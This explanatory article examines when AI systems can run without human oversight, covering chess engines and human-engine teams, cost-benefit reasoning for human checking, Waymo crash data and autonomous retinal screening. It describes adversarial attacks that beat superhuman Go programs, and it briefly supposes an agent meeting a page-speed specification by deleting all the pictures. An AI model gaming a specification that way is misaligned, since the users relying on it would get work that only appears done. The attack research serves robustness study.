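# Can AI systems be used without human oversight? Where machines already work alone, and where language models still need people

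## What does it mean for an AI system to work without human oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to tell it what to do, restrain or stop it while it runs, and check its output. Some fields still need much more of this work than others. Chess engines, programs that choose moves by searching ahead and scoring positions, play whole games without human help. Programmers who have AI write their code mostly still break the problem down themselves and review the result.

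Much of the current interest is in language models, which are AI systems that have learned from a very large body of text to predict and produce text, and that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model by itself produces an answer and stops. It becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and can use them over many steps to reach a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent a little more broadly, as software containing one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment. The actions are important for oversight because an agent may send an email before anyone has read it, whereas an answer on a screen has no effect until somebody uses it.

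### Three human jobs

Someone has to set the task. If the task is too big to hand over whole, someone may also have to divide it into parts small enough to solve and check one at a time, which engineers call decomposition. While the machine works, a person may approve or interrupt its steps, and afterwards a person may check the result.

A machine may not need people for one of these jobs but still depend entirely on them for another, though people tend to talk about the jobs together. A thermostat switches the heating on and off for years without anyone approving or checking its decisions, but somebody had to choose the temperature. When a machine translates a contract, nobody needs to divide up the text or watch the sentences appear, but a careful firm will still have a bilingual lawyer read the translation before anyone signs the contract.

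Whether a coding agent is "autonomous" depends on whether one means planning the work or carrying it out. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude did roughly 80% of the execution.

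Official definitions are usually narrower. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as at least one human operator actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, which leaves out setting the task. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert seminar, defines it as people monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to reduce its risks sufficiently. According to the seminar's legal contribution, the EU's AI Act covers only some of the things people might do around a machine. For high-risk systems, it requires a person who can step in during use, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

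A machine works alone, then, when nobody directs or checks the individual case. Someone may still have chosen the task long ago, and an auditor may study the error statistics at the end of the year. (The phrase "unsupervised learning" has nothing to do with any of this. It names a training method.)

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three terms describe the middle job, approving or interrupting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If neither holds, the person is out of the loop, a term that *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies to systems that run without direct human input or intervention. The same paper uses "human in command" for people who decide at a high level what the system does. A person can be both in command of a machine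 and out of its loop, as the owner of the thermostat is.

A person on the loop is useful only if there is time to notice trouble and act on it. A person in the loop has that time, at least in theory, but must review every case, and repeated approvals wear people down. Osmani calls this approval fatigue, when every request starts to look like the last one. As people gain experience with coding agents, they seem to move from being in the loop to being on it. By Osmani's account of an earlier Anthropic study, users with around 750 sessions were more likely than beginners both to let the agent's actions through automatically and to interrupt it.

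A system can work with little human oversight even when a person is formally responsible for the final decision. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody but frequently followed the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats such cases as close to automation, and argues that where operators rely heavily on a recommendation, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated.

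Engineers have tried for decades to put automation on a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these efforts from the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation, to recent scales for AI agents. A single scale cannot show that a system automates some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly addressed this by dividing a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A satnav, for example, gathers and analyses traffic data by itself and proposes a route, but a person still drives the car. The paper also warned that automation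 changes what people do and can give them new coordination work, when designers may have expected it only to reduce their work.

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their running example, the model and tools stay the same at every level, and so does the request, which is to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes over parts of the work. A consultant gives feedback on the plan and the sources but never takes control. The agent contacts an approver only when it reaches a login screen or needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

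Since the agent's abilities don't change along the way, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues, on which higher levels of autonomy become possible as capabilities grow. The two views are easy to reconcile if we distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it is able to do. A developer can make a highly capable agent ask before every click, or let a poor one act without asking, so permission to do a task alone is little evidence that an agent would do it well.

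### Needing a person and benefiting from one

The two performance tests concern ability. A machine does not need a person if it meets the required standard alone, and adding a person does not help if the two together do no better than the machine by itself.

Whether a machine meets the standard for a task is a separate question from whether a person would improve its work. A translation program might be good enough for a shop's website that the shop needs no translator, even though one would still improve the text. Or a machine might fall short of the standard and a person might be unable to help, because the person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Requiring that person to sign off on the work would not improve it. Most people have in mind a third case, where the machine falls short and a competent person brings its work up to the standard.

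People don't reliably leave a machine's good answers alone, so a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine by itself. The EDPS lists "systems combining human and machine work better" among the flawed assumptions about oversight, and Feng and colleagues note that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. The benefit test therefore requires comparing the pair with the machine alone. A trial that compares doctors using AI with doctors working without it shows only whether the AI helps the doctors.

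For the need test, Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as fully autonomous on those tasks. If it fails, a standby user gets a little more involved in each round, first only approving or rejecting, then giving advice, until the agent reaches the threshold. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs to reach the threshold. Because the procedure stops there, it cannot show whether more help would have raised the quality.

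Passing the need test can take thousands of error-free cases when the standard is strict. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, works through the statistics for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If the true error rate were η, the chance of seeing n correct cases in a row would be (1 − η)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below η, one needs enough correct cases to bring that chance down to 5%. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that takes about 2,995 cases, all correct. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 invoices from one supplier, all on one template, would not be enough.

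Neither test settles whether a person should be in charge, because there may be reasons for this unrelated to the quality of the output, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

### When checking pays

Even where a checker does improve the output, the improvement may not be worth its price. Suppose a machine gets a case wrong with probability p, and an uncaught error costs L. Without checking, the expected loss per case is p·L. Now add a checker, who costs c per case and catches and fixes a share d of the errors. The share 1 − d still gets through. The checker also makes mistakes in the other direction, spoiling a correct output with probability f, at a loss of M each time. The expected loss with checking is therefore c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M. Checking pays when this is smaller than p·L, which rearranges to:

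p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the losses the checker prevents, and the right side is the checker's cost and the damage the checker does. For example, a checker might catch 60% of errors (d = 0.6), spoil 2% of correct outputs (f = 0.02) and cost $20 a case. M is $500 throughout.

| Machine's error rate (p) | Loss from an uncaught error (L) | Loss prevented per case | Cost of checking per case | Does checking pay? |
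|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $30 | $29 | Barely |
| 1% | $500 | $3 | $29.90 | No |
| 1% | $50,000 | $300 | $29.90 | Yes |

The break-even error rate is about 9.7% with $500 at stake and about 0.1% with $50,000 at stake. L can realistically grow while M stays the same. For example, letting a fraudulent payment through may cost a bank a hundred times as much as holding up an honest one for a day.

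In the second row, the check would increase losses even if the checker worked for free, because it would prevent $3 of losses per case and cause $9.90. With these figures, this happens whenever the machine's error rate is below about 3.2%. As machines improve, checkers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

This reasoning long predates language models. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used expected values in the same way to decide whether a human or a machine should detect faults, weighting each one's misses and false alarms by the losses they cause. Factories had a simpler version. With a perfect inspector (d = 1 and f = 0), the inequality reduces to p·L > c, and the statistician W. E. Deming derived a criterion of this kind under which a plant should inspect every item or none. Papadakis, who tested it on several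 manufacturing cases in 1985, stressed that the process must be stable, with no batches from a day when something had gone wrong. The equivalent for AI would be keeping the same version of the model and giving it the same kind of cases on which p was measured. Some of the plants in those cases never improved their processes enough to stop inspecting every item.

Lonkar proves nearly the same rule for document-reading software, but uses one figure for all the errors that remain after review. Keeping f and M separate ensures that nobody forgets either. The checker's catch rate, d, has to be the rate for the errors this particular machine makes, so it can differ between machines. It also drops when people accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

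It also depends on how long the checker looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises with the time spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one worked example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if it slips through. Checking is then no longer worth the time once the machine errs in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts, and establishing that it does would take 352 drafts, all checked and all clean. Above that error rate, a sensible checker in the model who gets a better machine spends less time checking, and just as many errors slip through as before. This exact result depends on the assumed search curve, but regardless of the curve, a checker who overrates the machine will be quicker and let through at least as many errors.

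### Checks that need no person

A program, rather than a person, can decide whether an output is right. Examples of such automatic checks are test suites, which run a piece of software and compare its behaviour with what is expected, and proof checkers, which go through a formal proof line by line. For these checks, c in the inequality is close to zero, so they are worth using at error rates where a human reader would be a waste of money.

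It cannot decide what "right" means, so somebody has to write a specification, a statement of what the result must do that is complete enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. Osmani advises writing down the goal, the scope, a measurable stopping condition and the evidence that will prove the work is done before an agent starts. "Improve the user experience" fails as a specification because a program can't test it. A program can test "Make the page respond in under a second", but an agent could meet that requirement by deleting all the pictures if the specification doesn't require keeping them. Writing a good specification takes skill, and it moves human work from the end of the task to the beginning. For an open-ended task, such as a strategy memo, no rule or program can settle whether the job was done well, so somebody has to judge.

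Even without a full automatic check, a machine can help people choose which outputs to review. The inequality holds case by case, so a firm that knows which outputs are likely to be wrong can review those and accept the rest. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much this reduces review on six kinds of financial document work with four language models, allowing errors to remain in at most 1% of the output. When the tool gave only answers, people had to review all of them because they had no grounds for skipping any. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share people had to review fell to about 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. That is a large reduction, but the three set-ups that exceeded the limit would worry a regulated firm.

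Where judgement is still needed, human checking stays expensive while the machine's work gets cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this gap. Computing power lowers the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and on how long a mistake takes to show. In the model, firms deploy the output unverified rather than wait for it to be checked, and hidden risks accumulate. The inequality suggests one way this could happen even at a firm that weighs the costs. As Lijo notes, the person who pays for an uncaught error is often not the one who decided how carefully to check, and a firm that leaves other people's losses out of L will stop checking too soon.

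## Does a human still add anything to a chess engine?

People have played chess against machines, and later alongside them, long enough to leave a good record of when human help stopped mattering. In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. But machines were already ahead of all but the top 5% of humans in 1977, by Kasparov's estimate, which Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*.

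The best players stayed ahead of computers for another twenty years. Kasparov narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996. IBM then doubled its processing power, and in 1997 Deep Blue won a six-game rematch by 3½ to 2½, according to Naughton's book review *Kasparov*. Deep Blue examined 200 million moves a second and scored positions with a formula that people had written. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he could still tie matches with two commercial programs in 2003, but that by 2010 a $50 program on a home PC would crush most grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title.

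An engine that beats the world champion doesn't need a person's help to play at that level. Deep Blue's win doesn't show whether a person's help would make an engine play even better, because the match pitted a human against a machine and didn't test the two as a team.

### Putting the human and the engine on the same side

In 1998, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess. Each player had a PC beside the board and could consult an engine and a database of several million games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the engine had cancelled his advantage in tactical calculation by doing it for both players. The match suggests that an engine narrows the gap between two people. It couldn't show whether a person with an engine was better than an engine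 alone, since no engine played alone.

The freestyle tournaments, which began in 2005 on the website Playchess, came closer to a real test. Anyone could enter with any mixture of people and computers. Chess players call a team that combines the two a centaur. In Kasparov's account, centaurs dominated even the strongest machines, and a good player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the 2005 event. Kasparov credited their skill in "coaching" the machines to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat either a strong computer alone or a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

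Kasparov's formula became popular well outside chess, though it rests on a single tournament. The winners had three computers as well as a good process, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Calling the process better because the team using it won also involves some hindsight. But the centaurs' success against Hydra is good evidence that human help was useful, at least against the machines of 2005.

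### Regan's comparison

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested the idea on far more games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). The main freestyle series had eight events between 2005 and 2008. Regan took 850 performances from them, each at least 100 moves long, and compared them with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. He evaluated both sets with Stockfish 4, a free engine released in August 2013, after all these games had ended.

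Regan used three measures. The first was the share of moves on which a player chose the same move as Stockfish. The second was the average error, which is the average difference between Stockfish's value for its own choice and its value for the player's move. The third scaled this error to the balance of the game, since players tend to make larger raw errors when one side is already ahead. Both error measures left out positions where one side led by more than the equivalent of three pawns.

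If people had made no difference, freestyle teams would have taken about half of the top places on every measure. On matching moves, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly fewer than half. Freestyle teams still led on matching moves when Regan added engine events from the following five years, which included much newer programs.

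The teams may have chosen the best move more often and still made errors as large on average because their rare departures from the engine's choice were serious mistakes. One bad blunder raises the average error more than several tiny inaccuracies do, while the matching measure counts each of them equally. Some of the teams' error may also reflect a shortage of computing time rather than human weakness. The engine-only results with the lowest error came mostly from CEGT, an engine-testing group whose selected matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. The freestyle events allowed between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus some seconds per move.

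Another limitation is that Stockfish rarely took more than 20 seconds over a move, much less than the players had, so they may have found better ideas than it did. Regan argued that it could still compare the two groups, just as a coarse net can compare how many particles are in two bodies of water. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 as judge, which could have favored the many freestyle teams that had used earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish removed most of that concern. The study was still not an experiment, because the teams and the lone engines had different hardware, software and time limits, and nobody ran the same engine with and without its human. The results suggest that centaurs were at least competitive with engines up to 2008, and clearly ahead on one measure.

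### What the person did, and why there is less of it to do

Humans used to contribute by choosing the opening. At León both players had the same database, so an advantage had to come from a new idea that the database lacked. Today anyone can have an engine evaluate an opening. The technology site TechSpot describes masters playing their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that engines have checked and that both players know lead to equality. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish after starting from only the rules of chess, with no human opening knowledge.

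People also chose between engines when they disagreed. A team with three programs of similar strength could treat a disagreement as a sign that the position was difficult and spend more time on it. This works when the programs make different mistakes. Once one engine is clearly the strongest, taking a weaker engine's advice is usually a mistake. The person then only has to decide which positions deserve more time, and software can do much of that too.

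The most interesting human contribution was steering the game towards positions that engines misjudged. In Hamburg, Kasparov got out of trouble against one machine by offering a sacrifice that it should have refused. Early engines were vulnerable to this because people had written their scoring formulas, and an engine could discover what its formula left out only by searching far enough ahead. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) explain in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that AlphaZero's neural network learned to judge positions by playing against itself and surpassed the best hand-written formulas. Stockfish later switched to a neural network too. Humans now have fewer misjudged positions to aim for, and those positions are harder to recognise.

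All three contributions involve overruling the engine, or at least redirecting it. Like anyone checking a machine that keeps improving, the person who does this has fewer errors to catch over time and more good moves to spoil. If a good correction gains as much as a bad one loses, the person has to be right in more than half of all disagreements to help. A strong grandmaster might have managed that when disagreeing with the engines of 2005, but as engines improve, the same confident interventions that used to win games begin to lose them. Someone who intervenes only in a few familiar kinds of position can still be right most of the time, but will have fewer and fewer occasions to intervene.

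A human does add something when the opponent is also human. Engines look for the move that works best against the best reply, without accounting for which positions a particular person will find confusing. TechSpot describes a game from the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, played a move that engines had long rated as inferior. It took his opponent out of prepared lines, and Rameshbabu won. Tournaments ban engines during play, so players use them at home to prepare. The human contributes to that preparation by replacing the engine's goal of finding the best move with the goal of beating a particular opponent in a particular game.

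### The dispute over correspondence chess

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts the writer Gwern's view that the centaur era in chess, when human–computer teams outplayed computers alone, lasted barely a decade and that the human had become a liability. Gwern thought the era would have been even shorter if companies had not dropped chess research after Deep Blue, or if the freestyle tournaments had continued and exposed the change. In 2019, an essay in The New Atlantis still stated as fact that these teams were better than any computer playing alone.

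The dispute continues largely because those tournaments ended. The best remaining evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players may spend days or weeks on a move and use engines freely. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports on the 32nd world championship, which took more than two years. Jon Edwards of the United States won it with two wins and 14 draws, but we can learn little about chess from either win. One opponent made a trivial blunder, probably a clerical error in registering a move, and the other appears to have forfeited nearly all of his games. Apart from such cases, one of the other 120 games was won through ordinary play.

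Those who think humans still contribute can point to the effort behind these draws. Edwards described spending thousands of hours trying to win a single game, without success. According to The Spectator, players need powerful hardware, and patience and organisation to manage it. An engine also searches only to a limited depth, so it can miss a slow plan. A person who suspects such a plan can play out its first few moves and run the engine from the new position.

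Sceptics reply that an engine running unguided for thousands of hours on one game might find whatever Edwards found by guiding engines. That is plausible, but the championship can't test it, because every entrant is a person using engines.

The draws are compatible with both views. The human finalists may add nothing, leaving similar software to draw against itself, or they may all add a lot and cancel one another out. Draws may also be unavoidable once both sides play well enough. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that experts by then agreed that proper play on both sides should end in a draw, although 75% of the games in the 1886 title match had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games had a winner.

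A high draw rate does not even show that two players are equally strong. In a match of 1,000 games reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the other 839 against Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a point, that is a score of 57.45%. Chess measures strength on the Elo scale, on which a lead of Δ points predicts an average score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

AlphaZero's score corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, which is clear superiority despite the many draws. A player with one win and 119 draws would lead by only about 3. When play is close to perfect, better moves hardly affect the score, so we can't use the score to tell whether someone is making them.

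A better test would run the same engine on the same hardware for the same number of hours, with and without an experienced correspondence player in charge, and start the games from unbalanced positions. The Top Chess Engine Championship, one of the main engine tournaments, already uses such openings because its games would otherwise be mostly draws. Until someone runs this test, the sceptics have the stronger case for games played at normal speed, where a person has little time to find anything the engine has missed. With weeks per move, a human contribution remains possible, but it would have to be too small to detect among the draws.

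### How far ahead are the engines?

TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at around 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's highest ever. By the formula above, an 800-point lead predicts a score of 99%. Carlsen led the March 2026 list of the international federation, FIDE, with 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Stockfish is clearly stronger than Carlsen on any scale, but the exact size of the gap means little because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. CCRL (2026), another group that tests engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February, but that list is for a form of chess that shuffles the starting position, so the rating can't be compared directly with Carlsen's 2840.

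General language models started out very weak at chess but have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one tested model, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average Chess.com user, who was rated 611. By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on the scale of Lichess, another chess website, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each model played 32 games against engines of known strength.

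In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first among 39 language models in a combined ranking over ten games, including chess, but those ratings compare the models only with one another. chessbenchllm's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives the same model about 2243, which it converts to roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale. That would make it a strong club player, but the estimate comes from 13 games and could be off by 200 points either way. Results also vary between tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 in Bhaskar's test but has only 1587 on this leaderboard at the same "high" reasoning setting.

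Even the leading language model proposes an illegal move about once in 500 attempts. If these errors occurred at random and the model made 40 moves in a typical game, about one game in 13 would contain an illegal move. A chess engine doesn't make this mistake because it has the rules built in.

A language model can get much stronger at chess with a chess program built into it. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the neural network of an existing engine and trained it to explain its moves. The combined model played at a rating of 2697, near the median grandmaster and far above much larger general models. It was still weaker than the network it relied on, so a user who only wants the best move is better off using the engine.

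### Why chess suits a machine working alone

The mathematician Claude Shannon chose chess as a problem for computers in 1950 partly because its rules are clearly defined. The rules are a complete specification in the sense used earlier, so nobody has to explain to an engine what counts as winning, and no reasonable person disputes a checkmate. Both players also see the whole board, unlike in poker, where hidden cards allow bluffing.

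A program can check who won a game automatically, and doing so takes almost no computation. It can therefore learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself and adjusting its judgement according to who wins. AlphaZero needed no human games or teacher, and could practise for as long as its computers had time. The check applies only to whole games, and with around 10¹²⁰ possible games, no engine can prove that a typical middle-game move is best. An engine only has to choose better moves than anyone else, which doesn't require such a proof.

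A lost game also harms nobody, so developers can let an engine lose millions of games while it learns, and there is little reason to have a person approve each move. People still write the programs, buy the hardware and set up the tournaments, but they no longer help during the game itself.

Few jobs have all of these features. A reader of Gwern's 2018 post raised this objection, replying that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had promoted centaurs as a model for work, had made the same generalisation when chess supported their view. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection. Chess is weak evidence either for or against human–machine teams in offices and hospitals, so the question has to be settled by experiments on that work.

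### The trap in Go

Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them, gives a machine the same advantages as chess. Gwern thought that the centaur era in Go had lasted a year at best. Researchers then found that superhuman Go programs have a weakness that an amateur can see.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. During its search, the opponent could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It first learned to beat KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a new opponent, which found a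 more serious weakness.

In this second attack, the attacking program lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacking program took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program otherwise plays Go terribly and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

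KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers let the attacker adapt, using 8% as much computing as the defence, it won 92% of games. They also found an unrelated attack that makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly and lose a much larger fight as a result.

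Next they ran nine rounds in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, still beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting, but in only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. For the last defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They hoped that only the older design had trouble with large rings, but the transformer did too.

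More search did not make any of the three secure. With 65,536 positions per move, the best attacks still won 56% of games against the retrained KataGo, 42% against the program that came out of the arms race and 78% against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. But in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

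Having ruled out the network design, the researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practises only against copies of itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so it may never learn to recognise a ring in danger. Self-play let these programs surpass every human without human teaching, but it may also have left a gap that a person could quickly point out.

An error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how a machine will do against an opponent trying to make it fail. KataGo was strong on average, but that did not protect it from someone who had found the ring trap. The trap also complicates the claim that humans are now only a liability in Go. An amateur who knew about it could intervene in time, provided they had the discipline to leave KataGo's other moves alone.

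## Where else do machines already act without a person checking each decision?

Some machines already work alone even though their mistakes, unlike a chess engine's, could injure or kill someone. Driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads, and a few diagnostic systems issue results that no specialist reads. In Utah, a language-model system that renews prescriptions is supposed to move in stages to working without a doctor's review, but doctors were still reviewing every case in August 2026.

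### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-documented driverless taxi service. The passenger chooses the destination and the car does all the driving, including deciding when to brake, overtake or give way. The car has no human driver inside, and nobody approves its manoeuvres. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

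| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over that distance, the benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars had about three. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The advantage is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against a predicted 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169. This may be because other drivers often run into the back of a Waymo, but the published figures don't identify who hit whom.

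The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive in each county. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The company's researchers weight it towards the areas where its cars drive most, because the human rate varies from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the mileage of both is in the total, so counting the collision once would make human drivers look safer than they are. For the whole United States in 2022, the same records give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

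The most debatable step is a correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes. Without the correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, so they may slightly understate Waymo's advantage. The researchers also can't adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is riskier.

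A deeper limitation is that the benchmark averages all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. It can be used to estimate how crashes change when Waymo replaces ordinary driving, but it can't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for such drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a good reason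 to doubt the exact 68% figure, but sorting errors would have to be very large to produce a threefold difference by themselves.

Deaths alone are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below the American average. Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another.

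Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision. thevergetoday.pages.dev describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such incidents rarely appear in the crash reports that companies must send to the government. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, similarly argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that keeping a car from crashing is a different discipline from protecting the people inside it and at the kerb.

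### What people still do for the cars

When a Waymo car reaches a situation that its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to remote staff, who look at the camera images and answer or suggest a path. The software still controls the car. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars.

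This arrangement works only if the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late. Cars stood still in the streets, and Waymo suspended the service.

The staff can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped near a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's warning signals were active. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, the worker wrongly answered no and the car then drove past the bus.

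Other Waymos had passed stopped school buses without any such advice. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Austin's school district reported further cases even after a November software update that was supposed to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars by updating their software again. A flaw in shared software can endanger more people than one bad driver because it exists in every car that runs the software. But the company can also correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

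### Diagnosis with no specialist reading

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. Regular screening catches this, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software analyses the images. The result is either a referral to a specialist or, if the software detects no more than mild disease, a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

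The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial, and existing office staff took the pictures it analysed after brief training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded these without seeing the software's results.

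The pass marks, also set beforehand, were detecting 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clearing 82.5% of those without it (specificity). The system detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Because the analysis included only 198 patients with the disease, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%. The system gave a result for 96% of patients.

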